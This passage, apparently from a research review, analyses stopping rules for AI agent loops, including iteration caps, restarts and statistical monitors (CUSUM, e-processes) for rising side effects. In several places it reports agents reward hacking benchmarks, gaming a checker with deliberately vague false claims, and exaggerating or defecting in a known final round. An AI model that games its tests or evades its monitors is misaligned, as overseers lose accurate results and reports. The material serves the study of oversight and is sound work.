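| Attempts that reached 50 calls | 36.5% | 17.3% | 48% |
| Tasks solved | 139 | 158 | 149 |
| Solved only because of auto-submission | 33 | 24 | not reported |

Without auto-submission, GPT-5.2 would have solved 39.8% of the tasks instead of 52.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have solved 50.4% instead of 59.4%. Half of Claude's 48 automatically submitted patches were correct, as were about a third of GPT-5.2's 94. Auto-submission costs nothing to run, so this is a large benefit, at least for code that someone will test before using it.

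NS and colleagues didn't run the same models without the cap, so their experiment shows how much auto-submission recovered but not how much was still lost because of the cap. Kimi K2.5 reached the cap most often and still solved more tasks than GPT-5.2, so a high rate of capped runs doesn't by itself mean the agent is failing.

The way a user describes a task also affects which runs reach the limit. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) gave the Kimi K3 model five coding tasks, each described in twelve ways, from a full specification with examples to a short statement of what the user wanted. Smékal ran each description fifteen times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

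The first version of the experiment limited runs to 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. Sparse descriptions led to longer runs, so they were overrepresented among those cut off. When Smékal repeated these runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished. The repeats started from scratch, and the same prompt can take a different number of turns each time, so some might have finished within 60 turns on a second try. Still, the result suggests that nearly all of the capped runs would have finished if given more turns.

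Reducing a full specification to its header and user story raised the number of turns in successful runs by 16.4% and the cost by 29.7%, but had no clear effect on the share of tasks solved. The cap therefore most affected people who had written less, even though their tasks were no harder and the agent could usually complete them. The extra cost ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another, so a cap based on the average run could be harmless for one kind of request but cut off many runs of another.

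This bias would also distort an evaluation that compared short and long task descriptions under the 60-turn limit, because the short ones would appear to produce more failures. Smékal avoided this by raising the limit, but a team that sees only its capped results might conclude that the agent can't handle short descriptions. One model and five tasks are too few to say how large the effect is elsewhere. Teams could easily check for it, because a scaffold can record which users' requests reach its cap.

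### Where extra turns stop helping

Replay can also show how quickly runs reach a correct patch. In the Qwen3.6 runs that the researchers used to design their rules, 41% had a correct patch by step 20, compared with 65% at the end. These runs averaged about 50 steps. A 20-step cap with automatic submission would have kept about three-fifths of the solved tasks. The later steps were less productive on average than the early ones but still accounted for a large share of the solutions.

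Long runs aren't necessarily better. When two runs of the same task differed in cost and only one succeeded, the more expensive run was the successful one in 36% to 58% of pairs, depending on the tasks. Some runs are expensive because the agent is finishing a difficult job and others because it is lost, and a count of turns can't distinguish the two.

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tried to stop the lost runs by having the model judge its own progress. Their agents worked in text-based simulations of household tasks, scientific experiments and games, where they often repeated useless actions. One method adds an instruction telling the agent it may exit. Another asks the same model, after every action, whether the run should end. The table shows the second method's results with Llama 3.1 70B.

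| Simulation | Average steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 19.0 → 13.4 | 76.1% → 70.2% |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 26.4 → 13.3 | 49.1% → 42.0% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 31.4 → 17.4 | 34.4% → 27.8% |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, but a drop of 6 to 7 points is between 8% and 19% of the tasks the agent would have completed. The losses were much larger with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which stopped before it had a fair chance to finish. The check cut its BabyAI runs from 27.1 steps to 6.6, and completed tasks fell from 41.1% to 16.1%.

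The saving in steps is also larger than the saving in computation. With a check after every action, 13.4 steps in ALFWorld require nearly 27 model calls, more than the 19 calls without early exit. The checks produce only a yes or no, so they take less computation than ordinary steps, and Lu and colleagues suggest running them every two to five steps in practice. Fewer steps could be worth the extra calls for a physical robot, but might not be for a coding agent billed by the token.

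Requiring both methods to agree before the agent exited raised completion in ALFWorld to 80.6%, with 17.0 steps. The gain was about six of the 134 household tasks, and the researchers suggest that the changed prompts may have made the agent's behaviour more varied. In the other two simulations, the same requirement lowered completion by 7 to 9 points. The researchers also tried handing the task to a stronger agent after an early exit, which keeps some of the value of the work already done, and report better performance for the same total number of steps.

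Newer coding agents can make the opposite mistake and keep working after the patch is correct. *Done, But Still Working* reports that Qwen3.6, when asked at its first passing test whether to submit, answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests. Instructing it from the start to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%. Asking a fresh copy of the model, given the issue, the patch and the test result, saved 14.0%. Simply counting passes on the same runs saved 20.8%, and both of these methods lost 0.5 points.

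Training the agent to stop worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6 on its own runs, cut off where the tests had passed twice. Fine-tuning changes the agent's behaviour, so they had to test it with new runs. Over six rounds of training with different random seeds, the cost fell by 30%. The share of tasks solved fell by 1.2 points on average, with results ranging from a 3.1-point drop to a 1.2-point gain. When they instead cut the training runs at random points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks.

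Some loops don't have to stop at the right moment, because they keep their best result. In *AGENTDRC*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repair chip layouts that break manufacturing rules. Each iteration is a single tool action, such as moving a shape. The loop ends when no violations remain or when it reaches its iteration limit, and it returns the layout with the fewest violations from the run. Further iterations may waste money, but they can't increase the number of violations in the returned layout.

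This depends on a good check. A layout that satisfied every rule but damaged the circuit in some other way would still be chosen. The tests coding agents run themselves are a much weaker guide. In the replication, letting Qwen3.6 finish and then going back to the last patch that had passed its tests gained only 0.3 points, and it saved nothing because the run had already finished.

### Restarting a doubtful run

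A scaffold could also restart an unpromising run, since agents vary from run to run and a new attempt might avoid an early mistake. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents across four combinations of model and scaffold.

Replay also works for restarts, as long as the new attempt carries nothing over from the old one. The new attempt then gets the same inputs as any first attempt, so a different recorded run of the same task can take its place. The researchers stopped runs after 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another attempt, counting both toward one token limit. When that limit was 75,000, the replacement counted as a success only if it solved the task within the remaining 55,000 tokens.

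Both restart policies stopped half of the runs still active at 20,000 tokens. One chose the runs that a statistical model rated least likely to succeed, and the other chose at random. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Scaffold and model | Continue | Restart the lowest-rated | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
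| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing did better in all four settings. It solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 comparisons across different limits and thresholds.

In an invented example, half of all attempts at a task produce a correct patch within 75,000 tokens, but only 60% of those finish within 55,000. Continuing a run solves the task 50% of the time. Restarting at 20,000 tokens leaves 55,000, so it solves the task 30% of the time. Restarting is better only if the scaffold can identify a run whose chance of success has fallen below 30%.

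The scaffold would need to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and early in a run this was almost impossible. The monitors rated a successful attempt higher than a failed one only about half of the time. The researchers tried counts of the agent's actions, models trained only on differences between attempts at the same task, and a small fine-tuned language model, but all of them stayed close to chance at 20,000 tokens. By 60,000 tokens, the successful attempt was rated higher only 56% of the time in the largest set of runs, and 77% of those runs had already finished.

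The monitors were somewhat better at comparing different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. This explains why restarting the lowest-rated runs sometimes beat restarting at random. Srinivasan and colleagues divided the difference between the two policies into the effect of choosing which tasks to restart and the effect of choosing which attempt at a task to restart. The choice of attempt contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points and never determined which policy did better. In the two Qwen3.5 settings, the monitor helped mainly by avoiding restarts on tasks the agent would probably have solved anyway.

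This also makes it harder to abandon hopeless runs, and abandoning them accounted for about half of the ideal rule's savings. If a monitor can detect little more than the task's difficulty at 20,000 tokens, a developer would do better to estimate difficulty before the agent starts. This is easy with the results of earlier attempts at the same task, but predictions based only on the text of a new issue were much weaker.

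A second attempt may not help much, even with a full budget. When Qwen3.6 failed a task in mini-SWE-agent, another independent run succeeded only 16% of the time. Keeping the work from the first attempt seems more promising. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an existing system, FailFast-RestartSmart, that stops a run but passes its code changes to the next attempt. With one model and one setting of its failure monitor, the share of tasks solved rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing gave 66.8%. A scaffold that stops a doubtful run should therefore save its files, because a person or another agent may be able to use them.

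### Adding side effects to the calculation

Nearly all of these measurements concern tokens, steps and solved tasks. They cover the useful work lost to a limit, but seldom the side effects it prevents. Lu and colleagues mention that a robot repeating its mistakes could damage objects, but their experiments measure only progress and completion. A 4-point drop might be well worth accepting to prevent data loss but not to avoid a few untidy files, and a developer can't tell from these studies which of the two applies.

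The hidden tests in SWE-bench include some that passed before the agent began, so a patch that breaks an existing feature can count as a failure even if it fixes the reported issue. But the tests wouldn't necessarily detect a new security flaw, and the patches in *Done, But Still Working* leave out newly created files.

The same recordings could supply some of what is missing. Researchers could run a security scanner on each saved patch and replace Q in the decomposition with the number of vulnerabilities. Let v be the average number of vulnerabilities that later changes add in runs where the patch changes after the stop. Then

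vulnerabilities avoided per run = r · u · v

In the earlier illustration, with r = 0.8 and u = 0.4, if v were 0.25, stopping would avoid 80 vulnerabilities in 1,000 runs and lose 29 solved tasks. If v were negative, because the agent used its last turns to fix security problems, the same rule would still lose those tasks and would leave more vulnerabilities. Shukla's and Chen's experiments suggest that v could have either sign, depending on the starting code and on what checks each change.

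Harm outside the code, such as an email already sent, doesn't show up in a comparison of patches. To measure it, researchers would have to count the harmful recorded actions that came after the stopping point, without executing them again.

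## Stopping rules triggered by rising side effects

If developers can count the harm in each saved version of a recorded run, a scaffold can often make the same count during a new run and stop the run if the count rises. Such a trend trigger has four parts: a measure of side effects that the scaffold takes every round, a baseline for normal rounds, a threshold, and an action to take when the measure crosses the threshold.

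Suppose the company's agent publishes a batch of posts each day, and a checking program counts the false claims in each batch. The baseline is about two a day, the count in earlier runs that people judged acceptable. When the counts pass the threshold, the scaffold might stop the agent, go back to an earlier version or ask a person to look.

When harm persists from one round to the next, the measure should count only what the latest round added. Otherwise, a program with five old vulnerabilities would add five to the evidence every round, even if the agent had introduced no new ones.

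### Level, slope and cumulative sum

The simplest threshold stops the run when the count of side effects in one round exceeds a fixed limit. A slope threshold stops it when the count rises by a set amount, either from one round to the next or along a line fitted through several rounds. The fitted line is less sensitive to noise but slower to react.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several rounds. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954.

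S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the count in round t, k is the count the developer will tolerate per round, and S starts at zero. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long series of good rounds doesn't offset later harm. The table uses invented counts of false claims, with k = 3 and h = 4.

| Round | False claims (x) | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
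| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 (alarm) |

S was last at zero in round 3, so the rise probably began in round 4, and the scaffold could revert to the round 3 version.

The next table compares the three thresholds on four invented series. The level rule fires when a count is above 5, the slope rule fires when a count is at least 2 higher than the previous one, and the cumulative sum rule uses the same k and h as above.

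| False claims per round | Level | Slope | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Round 5 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| 2, 6, 2, 2, 3 | Round 2 | Round 2 | No alarm |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | No alarm | No alarm | Round 5 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | Round 1 | No alarm | Round 2 |

The slope rule fires soonest when harm rises gradually, but it also stops the run after one bad day and never fires when harm is high from the start. The cumulative sum doesn't fire after one bad day, and it detects a small, steady excess. The level rule fires soonest when harm is severe, and a scaffold can easily run it alongside the cumulative sum.

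All three rules would allow exactly three false claims a day forever, which is 30 in ten days. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, notes that studies of badly tuned cumulative sums usually assume the average after the change is above k. If the average is below k, an alarm depends on a chance cluster of bad rounds and may take a very long time. When harm accumulates, a developer should also limit the total.

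### False stops and late stops

Raising h makes false stops rarer but delays real alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay in monitoring deployed models.

As a rough example, suppose every round contains either 2 or 4 false claims. A quarter of the rounds contain 4 in a normal run, and three-quarters do after the agent starts to exaggerate. With k = 3, each round with 4 false claims adds one to S, and each round with 2 subtracts one unless S is already zero.

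| h | Normal ten-round runs stopped | Average rounds from the start of exaggeration to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 11% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 9.0 |

Each step up in h cuts false stops by about three quarters and adds about two rounds of delay. Nine rounds of delay may be acceptable in a loop of a thousand rounds, but in a loop of ten, h = 4 would prevent little harm, although it would rarely stop a normal run. A developer might accept the 11% rate of false stops for an agent whose mistakes reach the public, since a false stop would only leave some posts unfinished, but not for one that tidies code before a person tests it.

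### Why checking every round needs a correction

A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if it is run once, at a time fixed in advance. If a scaffold ran ten independent tests at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Successive checks in a loop share much of their data, so the real chance would be lower, but it still rises with every check. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes the general point that p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the decision to stop depends on the data.

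One correction is to divide the 5% among the planned checks, but this makes each check much less sensitive. Another is to calibrate on whole runs. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, took the highest cumulative sum from each healthy run and set the threshold h so that only a chosen share of those maxima exceeded it. This accounts for repeated checks, but h may be too low for runs much longer than the calibration runs, because longer runs have more chances to cross it.

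Anytime-valid tests work for any number of checks. They use an e-process, which researchers often explain as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets each round that something is wrong. The bets must be fair or worse if nothing is wrong, so that the expected wealth is at most 1 at whatever round the gambler stops. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, gives the formal definition and the resulting rule. Sound the alarm when the wealth K reaches 1/α. If nothing is wrong, then

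P(K ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% even if the scaffold checks after every round of a very long run. This guarantee follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

In an example with invented counts, the wealth starts at 1, triples after a round with 4 false claims and falls to a third after a round with 2. In a normal run, these rounds have probabilities ¼ and ¾, so the expected multiplier is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × ⅓ = 1 and the bet is fair. The wealth first passes 20 when it reaches 27, once rounds with 4 false claims outnumber rounds with 2 by three.

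The cumulative sum with h = 2 also needs a surplus of three, but it counts from its last zero. Suppose the agent behaves normally for ten rounds and then starts to exaggerate. By then the gambler in the e-process has typically lost about five more bets than he has won, so he needs a surplus of eight from that point to raise the alarm, which takes about 16 rounds. The cumulative sum takes about five rounds. But it would eventually give a false alarm in any endless run, after 72 rounds on average, while the e-process may never give one. For a loop that can go wrong late, the cumulative sum seems the better choice, provided the developer calibrates it for the length of the run.

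Researchers have begun to use e-processes on model outputs. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses one to decide when a model can stop reasoning. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared e-valuator, a 2025 method based on an e-process, with a plain threshold on the level of a safety score. Both methods used the same score after every step and the same labelled examples for calibration. On mathematics problems, the plain threshold caught roughly as many wrong solutions and caught them earlier, about halfway through. One version of e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit at the strictest settings on one model.

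The result makes sense for mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a solution and evidence doesn't have to build up. It is weaker evidence about harm that grows gradually. The quality of the score also mattered a lot. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when the score came from a checker trained for the task, but fewer than 80% when it came from a general-purpose safety model on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

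### Where the baseline comes from

All these thresholds depend on knowing what normal rounds look like. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical cumulative-sum methods often assume a known or simple distribution for normal data, an assumption that is impractical for text from generative models.

Dubey's experiments suggest that a developer who changes an agent's model should expect to collect a new baseline of healthy runs. Dubey's monitor watches each step of a run, including the agent's output, tool calls and response times. A small network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step, and the monitor keeps a cumulative sum of the prediction errors. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one small model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, it raised a false alarm in 75% of healthy runs and separated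 failures from healthy runs no better than chance. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

Setting an alarm threshold takes more runs than a small team might expect. The plain threshold of Schirmer and colleagues keeps false alarms within a chosen limit on average. For a 5% limit, their formula needs at least 19 calibration examples, even if none of them sets off the alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5% takes 59 normal runs without an alarm. After only 12 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as 22% at the same confidence level.

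A baseline taken from the opening rounds of the same run may already include some of the harm. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn conversations, where a turn is one user message and one answer. The models had to keep track of information such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and every answer was either right or wrong. When the models had the whole conversation in context, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy. A monitor that used the first 20 turns as its baseline would have treated most of this decline as normal.

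Accuracy over the 100 turns was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when the models were given an accurate summary of the current state instead of the conversation. The models Şenol tested are not the strongest available. The summary also came from a program that always had the right answer, so a model's own notes would probably help less. Still, removing the cause of the decline helped far more than any of the detectors did.

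### Retrospection: a review after a jump in the score

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the study of kernels and contest problems, comes closest to directly testing a trend trigger. In a procedure called retrospection, the model reads the history of its own search, including the code changes and visible scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it concludes that it is, the procedure adds the model's warning to the prompts for later steps.

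In some runs, Zhao and colleagues triggered the review at random, with a probability of 10%, 15% or 20% after each of the 100 search steps. In others, they triggered it whenever the visible score reached a new best. The table gives the hacking rates.

| Review | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| Random, 10% | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| Random, 15% | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Random, 20% | 79.9% | 53.6% |
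| At every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 and 19 points, but the trigger that worked best there raised it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. It is also hard to see why about 15 reviews per run would help when 10 or 20 do nothing, so the result at 15% may have little to do with how often the agent reviewed its work.

The test differs from a real trend trigger because its signal was a rise in the proxy, which genuine improvements also cause, and its response was a warning rather than a stop. The warning came from the same model that had written the code, and the search still rewarded only the visible score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-criticism isn't enough without stronger tests and constraints. A jump in the score could still be a good moment to run a few hidden tests, which use more resources but don't depend on the agent's assessment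 of its own work.

The hacking rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the reviews were worthwhile, because it falls both when the agent finds more genuine speedups and when the agent becomes too cautious to improve the visible score at all. The study doesn't report the share of real improvements under each setting, so it is unknown whether retrospection made the agent less helpful, or by how much.

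### Finding when hacking began

Researchers have also tried to find the point at which reward hacking starts, though during training rather than in deployed agents. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model with a judge that gave a bonus to answers with a known flaw, such as self-praise. Because they had added the bonus themselves, they could also calculate each score without it.

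The researchers used two thresholds to date the onset of hacking. The gap between the scores with and without the bonus had to pass one limit, and the share of top-scoring outputs that used the shortcut had to pass another. They tried twelve combinations of limits and took the most common date. In one run, all twelve dates fell within 4 steps of each other. In another, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. When hacking grows gradually, even a researcher with a clean measure of it can't give a single date for its onset, and the date a trigger gives depends partly on its threshold.

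Wang and colleagues then built a language-model agent to detect the onset by searching the training logs without access to the clean scores. With no limit on tool calls, its estimates missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps over six runs, and fell outside the reference ranges by only 11. With few tool calls allowed, it placed the onset too late in three runs, two of them near the end of training, when the shortcut was already obvious. In a fourth run it mostly raised no alert, and in a fifth its estimates were erratic.

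The agent needed enough tool calls to compare the beginning, the transition and the end. Simpler monitors, which judged 16 points in training one at a time, missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs. This suggests that comparing rounds reveals some hacking that is hard to see in any single round, although the monitors also differed in other ways.

Detection is harder in a live loop, because these detectors had access to the whole log, including everything after the onset. A developer who measures side effects only every tenth round to save money should expect a similar delay.

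### Delayed harm and weak warning signs

The most basic objection to trend triggers is that many side effects are hard to measure or appear late. The trigger with h = 2 already has an average delay of five days, so if customers' complaints arrive three days after each batch of posts, it will go off on average eight days after the exaggeration starts. The agent could wait for the complaints before each new round, but then ten rounds would take over a month.

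A better trigger would be a signal that rises before the harm does. Code complexity is one candidate because it correlated with vulnerabilities in Shukla and colleagues' experiment, but such signals have to be tested as warnings and not only as correlates. Şenol sensibly counts a signal as an early warning only if it triggers an alarm before a drop in accuracy would, keeps false alarms within a set limit, and does both on more than one model. None of the signals in Şenol's study met this standard.

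GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which would normally be reassuring, and a measure of logical coherence slipped only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model can settle on a wrong account of the facts and then reason from it consistently, so monitoring for signs of confusion will not detect this kind of failure.

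### Few rounds

A short loop also gives a test very little data. Suppose that 80% of the company's posts normally contain no false claim. Şenol derives the smallest drop δ in a share like this that a test on the recent average can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α · σ₀ + z_β · σ₁) / √(mW)

W is the number of recent rounds in the average, and m is the number of runs pooled. σ₀ and σ₁ describe the spread of results before and after the drop, and the two z values depend on the false-alarm rate α and the detection rate β. The table shows the smallest detectable drop for W = 20, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate.

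| Runs pooled | One check | Corrected for 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

With a single run and an average over only ten rounds, the same formula gives a detectable drop of about 34 points, even for one check. The agent's posts would have to go from eight accurate ones in ten to fewer than five before the scaffold could reliably detect the change. The detectors Şenol simulated did worse than the formula for a single run, needing a drop of about 50 points.

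A company with many copies of the same agent can easily pool runs to remedy this, but pooling works only if the runs go wrong at about the same round, as they might when a long context degrades the model. It won't help find the one run in eighteen that has gone wrong for unrelated reasons. A count of false claims contains more information than a yes or no, so a developer with a good measure could do somewhat better than these figures.

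### Sudden harm

Deleting a database is a single event, so there is no rising trend to detect beforehand. Giving the deletion a weight of 100 in the cumulative sum would set off the alarm in the same round, but only after the data was gone. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single code edit can introduce an exploit. Hacking may therefore also begin without a gradual rise.

Dubey compared the cumulative-sum monitor with one that needs much less compute and checks each step separately, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults such as loops and failing tools. The cumulative-sum monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the fault, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained.

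Many failures leave less time than that. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the point where they went wrong, and only 7% had nine or more steps left. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor caught about 5% of these failures, hardly more than random alarms would. It also missed very gradual changes of goal, since no single step looked surprising.

For known kinds of failure, a direct check is often better than monitoring a trend. Dubey also tested simple programs that recalculated an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received and confirmed that it had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and gave 11 false alarms. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the same set of runs, but they still caught 93% of failures in later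 runs with no false alarms. Nobody can write such a check for a failure they haven't thought of, so a trend trigger could still help catch unforeseen failures.

The same experiment gives some evidence on what to do after an alarm. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. Retrying alone recovered 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%, which raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% without spoiling any correct run. A false stop does much less harm if the scaffold can go back a few steps and carry on, but going back doesn't help when a tool is broken.

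### When the measure becomes a target

If the agent receives a count of false claims as feedback, the count can become a second proxy, and the agent may learn to phrase its exaggerations too vaguely for the checker to classify. The rise in hidden damage under Chen and colleagues' security analyser may be an example.

The scaffold can hide the count from the agent and use it only to decide when to stop. This removes the direct feedback, but the scaffold still selects for runs whose problems the checker misses if it restarts the agent after every alarm and keeps the first run that finishes without one. Best-of-n sampling selects for answers that the scorer overrates in the same way. The more restarts the scaffold allows, the weaker the evidence that a run without an alarm is sound. A developer can limit the restarts and have people check a random sample of the finished runs for false claims,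 without passing the results to the agent or the trigger.

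## How agents behave when rounds are scarce

A scaffold can hide the iteration cap from the agent, just as it can hide the readings that a trend trigger uses. If the scaffold announces the cap, the agent has fewer chances to game the proxy, but it might start gaming it earlier and use a larger share of those chances.

Suppose the agent games the proxy with probability p in each round, independently of the other rounds. The chance that it does so at least once in n rounds is

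1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rounds | Rate per round | Chance of at least one instance | Average number of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6% | 46% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 64% | 0.96 |

A cap of ten rounds still helps if it triples the rate per round, though much less than a silent cap would. The benefit disappears when the rate reaches about 9.6% per round, nearly five times the original 2%. That figure comes from setting (1 − q)¹⁰ equal to 0.98⁵⁰, which gives q = 1 − 0.98⁵.

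These figures assume that the job ends when the run does. If a developer splits 50 rounds of work into five capped runs, and the agent games the proxy in 6% of rounds, the chance that it does so at least once is 95%, which is higher than with no cap.

Gaming may also persist once it starts, as it did in the Wordle games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. If an agent games every round after its first success, a run of 50 rounds with a 2% chance of starting in each round contains about 19 gamed rounds on average. A run of ten rounds with a 6% chance contains about 3. However much the agent front-loads, the shorter run will have fewer gamed rounds than that average of 19, because it has only ten rounds. An agent can also front-load only if it finds an exploit quickly.

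### What a known last round changes

Game theory gives one reason to expect a known limit on rounds to affect behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 language models a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets none. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, yet both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

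When the game lasts ten rounds, a player can punish a defection by defecting in a later round. No round follows round 10, so each player gains by defecting then. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in round 9 can't earn cooperation in round 10, and they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and every earlier round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) states in a formal proposition that if both players know which round is the last, the only equilibrium is defection in every round.

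An uncertain end removes the starting point of this argument. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the expected total from cooperating throughout, and the right side is the expected total from getting 5 points now and 1 point in every later round. The inequality holds when δ, the chance of another round, is at least ½, so cooperation can last under that condition. The economists Fudenberg and Maskin published the general result in 1986.

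A reviewer or a checking program can have a similar effect in a feedback loop, even though the loop has no second player of this kind. Suppose the company's posting agent loses its access if someone catches a false claim. A false claim puts 40 rounds of engagement at risk when 40 rounds are left, but none in the last round. If the agent values future engagement, a known cap encourages it to exaggerate at the end, and backward induction could lead it to exaggerate earlier.

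A tight cap could also encourage an agent to game the tests even if it doesn't reason about punishment. If an honest solution takes 20 rounds and the agent has 10, gaming the tests may be its only way to get a full score.

### Language models in repeated games

Affonso's prompts gave every model the total number of rounds in the game. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
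|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half of the time in round 9, so its fall to zero in the last round is hard to explain unless it was responding to the known end of the game. For comparison, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Claude's decline is harder to interpret because some opponents were programmed to defect, so some of it may be retaliation. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may simply not apply backward induction.

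Gemini waited until the last round to defect, and GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, so neither pattern looks like front-loading. If a capped agent behaved like Gemini, each run would end with one bad round, whatever the cap. Splitting 50 rounds of work into five announced runs of ten would then produce five bad rounds instead of one. A developer who announces a cap should therefore check the final round most carefully, which is also the round whose output people usually keep.

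Cooperation lasts longer in some games with a hidden end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, each game stopped after 15 rounds, but the prompts showed only the current round number. Models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the last round. The experiments had no version with an announced end, so they can't show how much hiding it contributed.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared games that had a fixed number of rounds with games in which a random draw after each round determined whether play continued. They matched the expected lengths and compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, with people from an earlier experiment. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

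| Expected rounds | Models, fixed end | Models, random end | People, fixed end | People, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 21% | 38% | 10% | 27% |
| 4 | 24% | 38% | 21% | 38% |

The models cooperated more when the end was random, as theory predicts. In the top row, however, the expected length was one round, so the chance of continuing was zero and both versions were the same one-round game. People treated them alike, while the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the wording may have influenced the models more than the incentives did.

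The two Claude models account for nearly all the gap. The other four cooperated 9% of the time in each version of the one-round game. In the longest games, they cooperated slightly more with a fixed end (18%) than with a random one (14%). These models are old, but the comparison shows that a change of wording could easily be mistaken for an effect of scarcity.

Models can also react in opposite ways when a game is likely to end sooner. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that the game would end after each round from 10% to 75%. At 75%, Google's Gemini model always defected, while OpenAI's model always cooperated. A developer can't infer from game theory how a particular model will respond to a cap.

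Defection is also a legal move in all of these games, whereas an agent that cheats on its tests often breaks an explicit instruction. A model that defects readily in a game might still follow such an instruction.

### Repeated failure and other kinds of pressure

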